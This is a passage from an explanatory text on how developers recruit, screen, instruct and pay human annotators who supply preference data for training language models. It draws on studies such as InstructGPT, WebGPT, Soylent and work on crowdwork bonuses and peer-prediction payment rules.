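A requester can also ask candidates to do some of the actual work. Huang and colleagues recommend paid qualification tasks and cite a 2022 procedure by Lining Zhang and colleagues. Candidates did a short qualification task and then a longer "endurance" task, and the requester used the results to build a list of reliable workers. The second stage makes sense because many people can concentrate on a ten-minute test but lose interest during the real job. A paid trial also lets the requester turn someone away without a rejection that would damage that person's record.

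The effect of training is harder to determine. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the annotators agreed with each other about as often as the researchers did. But the team had also tested candidates and dismissed the weakest, so training was only one possible cause. To separate the effects of training and selection, a team could accept a group of candidates, train a random half, and compare the two halves' work on the same items.

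Training also makes annotators less like the public. Nakano and colleagues had taught their contractors detailed criteria, such as whether a reference supported each claim. They worried that real users might judge by other criteria, so they hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions for comparing WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. Trained annotators are a good choice for checking whether a model meets the researchers' standards, but people without the training may be better for finding out what ordinary users would like.

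### InstructGPT's screening test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the annotators for InstructGPT. The team wanted people who would recognise harmful outputs and understand the preferences of different groups. Candidates flagged texts that could cause strong negative feelings and ranked model outputs by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech. The team asked this because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

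The team aimed for 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6, but treated both as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. The agreement target was demanding. In the summary project, which involved a different task, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. These "held-out" annotators were there to check whether the preference for InstructGPT over the original GPT-3 extended beyond the people who had trained it, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training annotators. They also agreed with each other more often than the screened group did, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%. The paper gives margins of 1.3 and 1.5 points, which combine to about 2 points, so the gap of 4.7 points is unlikely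 to be due to chance.

The lower agreement doesn't show that the test picked worse annotators, because the test measured agreement with the researchers, which is only loosely tied to agreement among annotators. If two people each match the researchers 75% of the time and their disagreements with the researchers are independent, they agree with each other only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The test also favoured people who notice subtle problems, and they may weigh those problems differently. The unscreened annotators may have used a simpler rule, such as picking the longer answer, which produces perfect agreement if everyone follows it. Or the held-out group may have seen easier comparisons. Two percentages aren't enough to choose between these explanations, but they are a good reason not to treat high agreement as proof that screening worked.

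Selecting for agreement may also remove people with good judgement. Suppose a test has 40 comparisons, of which 30 have a clearly better answer and 10 are a matter of taste.

| Candidate | Clear cases matched | Taste cases matched | Total | Result at a 75% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' taste | 27 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 87.5% | Passes |
| Careful, has a different taste | 27 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 72.5% | Fails |
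| Less careful, shares the researchers' taste | 22 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 75% | Passes |

These numbers are invented, but any test that mixes the two kinds of item can produce this result. The team would lose the second candidate before collecting any data, and no later analysis could recover that person's view. A better test would score only the comparisons on which the researchers agree and can explain why they do. The researchers could still ask about matters of taste without scoring the answers.

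Bai and colleagues ran into a related problem at Anthropic. They tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between two replies on those topics. A cutoff on these scores would have removed some of the people they most wanted. They instead selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well, but they did not establish that this was true. They later checked about 320 of the crowdworkers' choices and agreed with only about 63% of them, but this is weak evidence of poor judgement because "helpful" and "harmless" were so loosely defined.

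### When a few people supply most of the data

Screening reduces the number of annotators, and uneven workloads mean that even fewer people supply most of the data. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The team reviewed these workers first and eventually had about 30 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. About half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. The Mechanical Turk workers chose to do more, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed.

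The number of annotators can overstate how varied a dataset's sources are. One measure that accounts for unequal contributions is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the annotators' shares of the data. If everyone contributes the same amount, the result equals the number of annotators. For WebGPT, five of the 56 contractors provided half of the data, so the result is at most about 18, which assumes equal shares among those five and among the other 51. By this measure, the dataset was no more varied than one from 18 people who contributed equally.

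Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT, then a leading language model, on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. When they added a code identifying the writer to every example, accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on one could have been due to chance. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also recognise many of the busiest writers from the text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with a score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

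Geva and colleagues then trained the model on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The unseen writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers took the five busiest writers in each dataset, moved between 10% and 30% of each writer's examples into the training data, and tested the model on the rest. On two of the datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. A few extra examples would hardly make difficult questions easy, so the model must have picked up the writers' habits. On the third dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy changed little.

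The effect should be weaker in preference data, because choosing the better of two answers reveals less about an annotator than writing a question does. It could still occur, since Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation. A reward model could in principle recognise the style of a worker who contributed many conversations and learn to associate it with that worker's preferences.

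Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on preference data. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. This is reassuring, but all five groups came from the same small pool of annotators, so the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people whom the screening had turned away.

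Geva and colleagues recommend that different annotators supply the training and test data. A preference project can do this cheaply by reserving a few annotators for the test data. To learn about a wider public, it would have to recruit some of these annotators elsewhere and skip the agreement test for them.

### Lawyers, bankers and programmers

Recruiters have since moved towards people with professional qualifications. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how firms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 find programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Pay can be $150 an hour or more. WebGPT was an early step in this direction. Its contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree because the work was difficult.

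Professionals are most worth hiring when an answer contains errors that only a specialist would notice. Suppose a tenant asks a model how long they have to appeal against an eviction, and one of two answers gives the wrong deadline. A ten-minute comparison by a lawyer paid $150 an hour costs $25, which would buy ten comparisons from people paid $15 an hour. If none of them knows the deadline, all ten may prefer the wrong answer because it reads better.

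A lawyer is a less obvious choice for deciding which answer a worried tenant would understand, because lawyers are used to legal language and may not notice what confuses other people. A developer could ask lawyers whether each answer is correct and ask tenants which one is clearer, rather than have either group give an overall verdict. This would also save money, because the lawyers would have less to do.

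A qualification, like an approval rating, is indirect evidence. Someone can know the law well and still read two long answers carelessly. An interview, whether with a person or an AI system, tests how well candidates talk about their field, which is also quite different from annotating. Specialists can also be scarce, and a project that finds only three tax lawyers will train its model on the habits of three people. Snow and colleagues suspected that experts' ratings of headlines reflected individual bias, which could matter in tax law too.

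A developer could test whether professionals are worth the extra money. It would plant known errors in otherwise good answers, then give the same pairs of answers to lawyers and to trained annotators without a law degree, with enough time for both groups to look things up. Comparing the share of errors each group caught with what each group cost would show where the degree matters. If every candidate first did an hour of paid trial work, the developer could also check whether performance in that hour predicted the results better than the degree did.

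## Writing the question and the instructions

Careful recruiting does little good if workers can finish a task fastest by doing it badly. The 2008 study of Wikipedia articles largely solved this problem by changing the form, without adding worker screening.

### Making careless answers as costly as careful ones

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) asked workers to judge 14 Wikipedia articles and compared their ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In the first version of the task, workers rated each article from 1 to 7 on its writing, accuracy, neutrality, structure and overall quality, then wrote what they would improve. They earned five cents per judgement. A worker could finish in seconds by clicking five numbers and typing "None".

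In the second version, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords that summed it up. They then rated its overall quality and explained the rating. The researchers could check the counts, and a worker could hardly write sensible keywords without looking at the article. The researchers wanted to make a believable fake answer take as much effort as an honest one.

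| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time per judgement | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Judgements finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The fall in invalid answers is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size means little. Eight people gave 73% of the suspect answers in the first version, and the second version ran afterwards, so much of the improvement could have come from a few people not taking part again. If the new form deterred them, that is also a success. The researchers also judged suggestions for improvement in the first version but mainly keywords in the second. With only 14 articles, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

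Kittur and colleagues thought the new questions also helped honest workers, because administrators look at things like references and structure when they judge an article. But someone who has just counted the references may give them too much weight, so the checkable questions should concern things the requester wants people to consider.

### When the quickest check is the wrong one

Many of the Wikipedia raters ignored what the requester wanted, but the annotators in OpenAI's 2019 summary project may have taken a shortcut while following their instructions exactly. The instructions from Ziegler and colleagues did not mention copying. A summary was good if it was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and bad if it contained information that wasn't in the text.

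After training on 60,000 answers, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they chose the first three sentences of the source over the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to produce an accurate summary. They checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The original model sometimes copied, the copies were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. But this doesn't explain why annotators also preferred copies to summaries written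 by people. The researchers suspected that annotators were taking a shortcut, since looking for copied sentences is much quicker than checking a paraphrase, but they did not test this.

The next project provides some indirect evidence. On news articles, annotators working for Stiennon and colleagues also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking, so the preference was probably not just a shortcut. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying now did poorly, which fits the idea that the 2019 annotators had been judging Reddit summaries by the wrong standard. But the 2020 team had also selected its posts and human-written summaries more carefully, which could explain some of the change.

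Telling annotators to penalize copying would have been the obvious fix, but requesters can only write such rules for faults they foresee. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing the best of four summaries. These answers should be easier to check, because two people can agree that two problems are real even if they disagree about which is worse.

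Written descriptions might have exposed the misunderstanding early, since the researchers would have seen many remarks about accuracy and hardly any about copied sentences. But an annotator who sees nothing wrong with copying won't report it, and a written description can't be used directly in a formula that learns from wins and losses.

### Splitting a task into stages

If one question asks people to do several things, they can do the easiest and neglect the rest. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) ran into this problem when they built *Soylent*, an add-on for Microsoft Word that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. One worker, given a paragraph full of errors, corrected a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted a string of ten synonyms.

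Their solution, called Find-Fix-Verify, gives the work to three groups of people. To shorten a paragraph, the system goes through these steps:

1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The system keeps a passage if at least two of them mark it.
2. **Fix.** Five workers rewrite each of those passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked part.
3. **Verify.** Five new workers flag rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them. Nobody who wrote a rewrite may vote.

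Separating the first two steps stops a worker who wants to do as little as possible from choosing the easiest error. It also lets the system identify which edits address the same problem, so people can compare them.

In the proofreading test, workers found 33 of 49 errors and the system produced a correct fix for 29 of those 33, even though 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. The vote worked less well in the shortening test, where it removed only 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites and rejected 15 good ones. Bernstein and colleagues did not give the same paragraphs to workers in a single stage, so their results show that the method is workable but not how much splitting the work into stages helped. Shortening was also fairly expensive, at an average of $1.41 per paragraph.

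Stiennon and colleagues split their comparison task for a different reason. They defined a good summary as one that informs somebody who will never read the original Reddit post, and a person who has already read the post is badly placed to judge that. Annotators therefore read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before they saw the post. They then read the post and compared the summaries.

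In one of their examples, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, with a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier. He mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years but that they never went on dates. The human-written summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who has read the post will understand this, but a new reader could easily think that he has just left a long relationship, or that he is finally taking his girlfriend out. Stiennon and colleagues found the extra step helpful for revealing such ambiguities, but they did not report a comparison with annotators who skipped it.

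### Choosing an answer format

The requester also has to decide what kind of answer to collect.

| Format | What the annotator does | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two outputs | Needs no shared scale | Both outputs may be bad |
| Rating | Gives each output a number | Shows how good each output seems | People use the numbers differently |
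| Ranking | Puts several outputs in order | Yields many comparisons per prompt | One misread output spoils several comparisons |
| Separate criteria | Judges accuracy, clarity and so on one at a time | Shows why an output did well | Takes longer, and someone must weigh the criteria |
| Tie or "can't tell" | Declines to pick a winner | Avoids forced guesses | Gives people an easy way out of hard items |

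Ziegler and colleagues first used ratings from 1 to 10 but later abandoned them. Two good annotators could rank outputs in the same order but use different parts of the scale. Many scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Annotators also adjusted their standards as the model changed, which made early and late scores hard to compare. In a direct comparison, one person judges all the outputs at the same time and by the same standard.

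Annotators chose the best of four outputs instead of rating them, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more outputs. Each choice shows that the winner beat the other three. A full ranking of four outputs would give six pairwise results, but they are not independent, because misreading one output may make three of them wrong.

A team can use different formats for different purposes. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons for training on a nine-point scale that recorded how confident the annotator was that one summary was better. Low-confidence answers were less useful for training the reward model, but leaving them out made the model worse. To evaluate finished models, the team asked for separate 1-to-7 ratings of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and defined 1, 4 and 7 for each. A summary could score no higher than 5 for accuracy if it contained any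 statement, however small, that wasn't in the post. Such rules leave annotators less room to invent their own scales.

A tie and "can't tell" mean different things. A tie is evidence that two outputs deserve about the same score, and a developer can count it as half a win for each. "Can't tell" means the annotator wasn't able to judge between them. If a form offers only a tie, annotators who don't know the law may choose it when comparing a right and a wrong legal answer, which teaches the reward model that the two are equally good.

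Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same preferences. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, counting the higher-rated response in each pair as preferred and equal ratings as a tie. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs.

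Most of that figure comes from the 45.0% of pairs in which one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, but that is still about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures were calculated somewhat differently, but they suggest that ordinary disagreement could explain most of the mismatch between formats. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would also have to ask for the same kind of answer twice.

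The formats seemed to draw attention to different qualities. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The choice of format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, one on ratings and one on comparisons, both collected from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and people judged the picks against responses from a stronger model. When people compared responses directly, the small model's win rate rose by 11.2 percentage points with the comparison-trained reward model and by 5.3 with the ratings-trained one. When people rated responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, too close to show which reward model was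 better. A developer who trains on comparisons and evaluates only with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Some researchers want to move beyond these formats. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and lists it alongside demonstrations, corrections and comments. Its framework is useful for listing the options, but requesters still need to find out which kinds annotators can give reliably.

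The design of the screen can make even a pairwise choice more reliable. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. The participants overlooked details, got tired and worked out their criteria as they went along. One treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure until he saw the robot pick one up anyway, so his early and late answers followed different rules. The researchers then built an interface that highlighted unusual features of each video, marked the relevant moments and gave feedback on consistency. In a test with 42 people, those who used it answered more consistently than those with a plain interface, but took longer over each pair. The added consistency does not necessarily make the answers better, since people may agree because the screen pointed them all to the same details.

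### Trying out the instructions

A requester who has thought about a task for weeks has trouble noticing what the instructions leave out. In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues asked seven experienced requesters to write three tasks each. In one task, workers had to decide whether websites supported the legalization of marijuana, opposed it, or did neither. A worker might not know how to classify a newspaper's neutral report of a court decision in favour of legalization, even though the task seems simple.

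A few workers tried each task and commented on it, and the requesters then revised their designs. The researchers assigned new workers at random to the original or the revised version. The requesters compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced each, and preferred the revised version's results 51 times and the original's 31 times.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than the Wikipedia study that task design affects the quality of the work. It is weaker evidence that the workers' comments helped, because the requesters might have improved their tasks just by writing a second draft. The 82 judgements also came from only seven people. Nearly half of the workers' comments were about the interface and its accessibility, and others were about vague instructions, missing examples and bad grammar. A requester who only rereads the instructions would miss many of these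 faults.

Adding examples to the instructions, which workers often request, can lead workers to repeat the examples' wording. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or similar items, and identified the most common word pattern in the examples that each dataset's instructions gave. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items that workers wrote followed that pattern. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used "How long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions, although "For how much time" would have worked just as well.

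To check whether some of these patterns are simply the natural way to ask, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The main pattern was much rarer without examples. More examples don't necessarily help if they look alike. In another dataset, four of the 11 examples (36%) asked for a name in the same way, and workers used that wording in about 59% of their questions. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a varied and growing pool.

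These workers were writing, whereas annotators who compare two outputs have no wording to imitate. The danger for preference data is that they may imitate the choices in the examples instead. If the longer answer wins in every example, an annotator may reasonably conclude that the requester wants length, even if nobody says so. This matters for projects like the one in 2019, where annotators learned the task partly from comparisons that the researchers had labelled.

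### One question, rewritten

Suppose a requester shows annotators the post about the first date with two summaries and asks, "Which summary is better?" Summary A is the human-written one, which also calls the man "terrified". Summary B, from Stiennon and colleagues' trained model, says he is going on his first ever date, is cycling to the beach, and would like tips. Most of its phrases come from the post.

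One annotator might pick A because it is short and lively, another might pick B because it is clearer, and a third might reject B for copying. All three would have answered honestly. The requester could improve the question as follows.

| Change | New wording | Fault removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the reader and the purpose | "Which summary would better inform someone who will never read the post?" | Annotators use different ideas of "better" |
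| Set priorities | "Accuracy comes first. If both are accurate, prefer the one that uses its own words." | Annotators reward copying, or don't know whether it matters |
| Ask for an interpretation first | "Before you open the post, write one sentence on what each summary tells you." | Knowing the post hides ambiguity |
| Ask for problems | "Quote anything in each summary that the post does not support, or write 'none'." | A random click takes less effort than a careful check |
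| Add two options | "Equally good" and "I can't tell, because ..." | Annotators have to guess |
| Vary the examples | Winners of different lengths and styles, in both positions | Annotators copy a pattern from the examples |

An annotator using the new form might write that the man in summary A has just left a three-year relationship, then open the post and find that this is wrong. The annotator would then prefer B because it is more accurate, and B's borrowed phrases would no longer decide the choice. If the annotator still chose A, the requester could tell from the written answers whether the cause was a misreading of the post or a different weighing of the faults.

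The requester should then try the form on a handful of annotators. One of them may well ask whether "terrified" counts as an unsupported statement, since the man describes himself as "really nervous" and "a bit scared". The requester probably hadn't thought about exaggeration, and can now add a rule for it before collecting thousands of answers.

The new form will take several times as long to fill in. A team can limit the extra time by requiring the written steps for only some items, as the WebGPT team did, but it also has to pay workers for that time. Kittur and colleagues report changing only the rating task, so the payment presumably stayed at five cents. At the median times, workers would have earned $2 an hour on the first version and about 73 cents an hour on the second.

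## Pay, incentives and working conditions

The longer Wikipedia form produced better answers, even though it apparently cut workers' hourly earnings by almost two-thirds. The first experiments on Mechanical Turk also suggested that pay hardly affects quality, but later experiments showed that the effect depends on the task, the size of the payment, and what workers think they have to do to receive it.

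### More pay, more work

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts asked workers to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. Workers could sort as many sets as they liked, and each was randomly assigned a pay rate, from nothing to 10 cents per set. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately. According to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), Mason and Watts also found that people worked harder when they were paid only for finishing a bundle of tasks than when they were paid a little for each task.

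One reason higher pay may not improve the quality of work is that a fixed price pays the same for careless and careful work, so workers who want more money do better to start the next task than to take more care. Mason and Watts suggested another reason. When they asked workers what a fair payment would have been, the better-paid workers named higher amounts. Everyone seemed to start from the price they had been offered and conclude that they deserved somewhat more, so higher pay didn't make anyone feel generously treated.

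*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) tested whether this habit also makes bonuses for good work less effective. Each worker did two similar tasks in a row. In one version of the experiment, workers clicked on a target that kept switching places and earned a bonus for more than 400 clicks in three minutes. In the other, they earned a bonus for finding all five differences between two pictures. Each task paid a base of 1 cent, and the bonus was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents.

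When both tasks carried the same bonus, people offered 32 cents did no better than people offered 4 cents. Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. When the bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4, scores of roughly 300 clicks fell by 64 clicks more between the first task and the second than they did when the bonus stayed at 32. In the picture task, the number of differences people found, out of five, fell by 0.76 more. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 increased scores by 49 clicks relative to keeping it at 4.

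Yin and colleagues left out anyone who could not say afterwards how the bonus had changed, so the results cover only people who noticed the change. Annotators who live on this income would surely notice. If the effect also occurs in preference work, a vendor that cuts its rate halfway through a project may get worse answers than one that pays the lower rate from the start.

### When a bonus improves the work

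By the early 2010s some researchers had found that bonuses improve crowd work and others had found no effect. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) explained much of the disagreement by testing bonuses on four tasks. Workers earned 50 cents for each task, and some could earn another dollar if their work was good enough.

| Task | Workers | Condition for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did slower workers do better? |
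|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an article with 20 planted typos | 1,000 | Finding 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Deciding whether pictures in 20 pairs are identical | 800 invited | 80% correct | More correct answers than under any other payment | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | 90% of the words correct in one image | No clear effect | No |
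| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words correct | No clear effect | No |

Bonuses helped in the two tasks where people can do better by trying harder. In the handwriting task, workers already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. In the speech task they got only 75.4% right, but a bonus does not help someone who cannot make out an accent. Ho and colleagues therefore advise requesters to run a small trial at a fixed price and see whether people who take longer produce better work. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it rests on only four tasks, and slower workers may also be more careful in general.

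A bonus also has to be large enough to affect the work. In the typo task, 5 cents made no difference, but workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus. This fits a 2011 study by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, which found little difference between most of the 14 incentive schemes it compared on Mechanical Turk. Its bonuses for good work were 3 cents on top of 30. By contrast, even the smallest bonus Yin's group offered was four times the base payment. It may already have brought out everyone's best effort, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison.

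The bonus threshold mattered less, as offering the bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found worked about as well as offering it for finding 75%, though asking for 100% seemed to discourage people. Asking for "at least 5 typos" gave much worse results than asking for 25%, even though 25% was at most five typos. Workers did not know how many typos the article contained, so the percentage may have made them aim higher.

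Simply giving everyone the extra dollar also produced 1.3 more typos, but cost $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus. Ho and colleagues explain this surprising result by the fear of rejection. Their model gives a worker's expected gain from producing work of quality q:

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the worker's effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose careful reading adds 25 cents to a worker's effort cost. She thinks it raises her chance of being paid at all from 70% to 95%, and her chance of a bonus from 20% to 70%.

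- With a base payment of 50 cents and no bonus, care earns her 12.5 cents on average, so she hurries.
- A 5-cent bonus raises this to 15 cents, and she still hurries.
- A $1 bonus raises it to 62.5 cents, so she reads carefully.
- With a flat payment of $1.50, care earns her 37.5 cents, because she has more to lose from a rejection.

The model also correctly predicts that workers will put in less effort if payment is guaranteed. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers who weren't offered a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Workers may also have taken the promise as a sign that the requester expected very little, so the experiment doesn't prove that fear of rejection was the cause. Still, the risk of rejection may have improved their answers, even though it is hard on workers.

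Preference comparisons include some judgments that extra effort can improve and others where it is less likely to help. An annotator who spends longer on two legal answers may find that one gives a wrong deadline, and a bonus could pay for that time. Extra effort is less likely to help with the choice between a formal and a friendly tone, and it isn't obvious what a bonus would reward in that case.

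### Paying people for matching each other

A bonus for good work requires a way to judge quality, such as gold questions or a comparison with other people's answers. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 preference annotators on Prolific could earn a bonus worth half their base payment by answering all the gold questions correctly. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 schemes and found that only two clearly improved answers, both of which tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers.

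If annotators are paid simply for agreeing, they can all click the left-hand answer and agree every time. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed not to reward this. As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, these rules score people by how their answers correlate with those of their peers, so nobody has to know the right answer. One simple version takes the rate at which two people agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their answers match on different items. If everybody clicks left, both rates are 100% and the score is zero.

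To illustrate this rule with invented figures, suppose annotators compare pairs of model answers shown in random order, and honest annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and pick the longer answer 60% of the time.

| What one annotator does | What the others do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | Judge honestly | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
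| Clicks at random | Judge honestly | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer | Judge honestly | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Picks the longer answer | Pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The method is attractive because, as the first three rows show, an annotator earns the most by being honest as long as the others are honest. But in the last row, a group that ignores quality and looks only at length earns more than twice as much as an honest group. This might happen without any conspiracy if annotators individually noticed that length is an easy way to match other people. The developer would then be paying for the kind of consistent bias that a reward model learns best.

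Peer prediction can also fail on matters of taste, because it relies on a person's own reaction being a good clue to how others will react. Suppose 80% of annotators like brief answers and 20% like detailed ones. On pairs that differ mainly in detail, an honest annotator in the majority matches a randomly chosen annotator about 80% of the time and scores 0.30, while one in the minority matches about 20% of the time and scores −0.30. The minority annotator can earn more by guessing what the majority likes, and the developer then never learns that the minority exists.

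Even without differences of taste, the guarantee usually applies only to average scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the annotator. A developer who gives a bonus to everyone above a cutoff breaks that condition. An annotator whose honest work reliably falls just short of the cutoff may do better with an erratic strategy that scores lower on average but sometimes exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing peer prediction method naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions, and they propose a stricter standard for new ones.

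Research on these rules has moved closer to AI training. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons, but it still pays people according to how well their answers fit with other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models instead of paying people. Its guarantee holds when participants start from different beliefs, but only approximately and with large numbers of participants. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers checking whether annotators give the same answer when they see a comparison again. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but someone who always picks the longer answer would pass easily.

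### By the task or by the hour

A developer who cannot measure quality still has to decide what to pay for. Mao and colleagues tested three ways of paying workers to examine graphs of a star's brightness and mark the small dips that can appear when a planet passes in front of it. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs so they could check the marks, but pay did not depend on accuracy. Each way of paying encouraged a different kind of cheating, and the researchers set a limit for each.

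| Payment for | Easiest way to earn more | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each graph | Click through without looking | At least 5 seconds per graph |
| Each dip marked | Mark dips everywhere | At most 8 marks per graph |
| Time worked | Do nothing | Session ends after 3 minutes without activity |

The three schemes paid workers about the same overall but led to significantly different accuracy and working times. Mao and colleagues concluded that a requester with a fixed budget can trade accuracy against speed by choosing among the schemes. Many workers said they had stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work. Workers on Mechanical Turk seem to have cared about quality even when the requester didn't pay for it, presumably because they feared having their work rejected.

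Factories faced the choice between hourly and piece-rate pay long before crowd work existed. Mao and colleagues cite a study of Safelite, a company that installs car windscreens. When it switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen, productivity rose by 44% and workers earned more. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged hasty, low-quality work. Such a policy is much easier to apply to windscreens, where a bad installation can leak, than to preference judgments.

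An annotator paid $2 per comparison earns $15 an hour if each one takes eight minutes, and $24 an hour if she reads faster and finishes in five. The developer may never notice the difference. An hourly wage removes this incentive to rush, but then some people may work slowly or not at all. OpenAI paid annotators by the hour in its 2020 summary project and in WebGPT. The summary project also kept only annotators who were fast enough, so they still had some reason to hurry.

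In 2022, Anthropic paid some crowdworkers per task and others by the hour. The Mechanical Turk half of its select group supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, and Bai and colleagues say one reason was that pay per task encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour. However, the two groups came from different platforms, and the Mechanical Turk workers also signed up for more tasks. Bai and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two groups' choices either, so their experience is good evidence that pay per task brings in data quickly but only weak evidence that it makes the data worse.

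### What the price of a task leaves out

Requesters usually set a price based on how long a task takes. Workers also spend time looking for tasks, reading instructions for tasks they then abandon, and doing work that requesters reject. Suppose tasks pay $6 an hour. A worker who spends a third of her time searching and loses 5% of her earnings to rejections makes $3.80 an hour.

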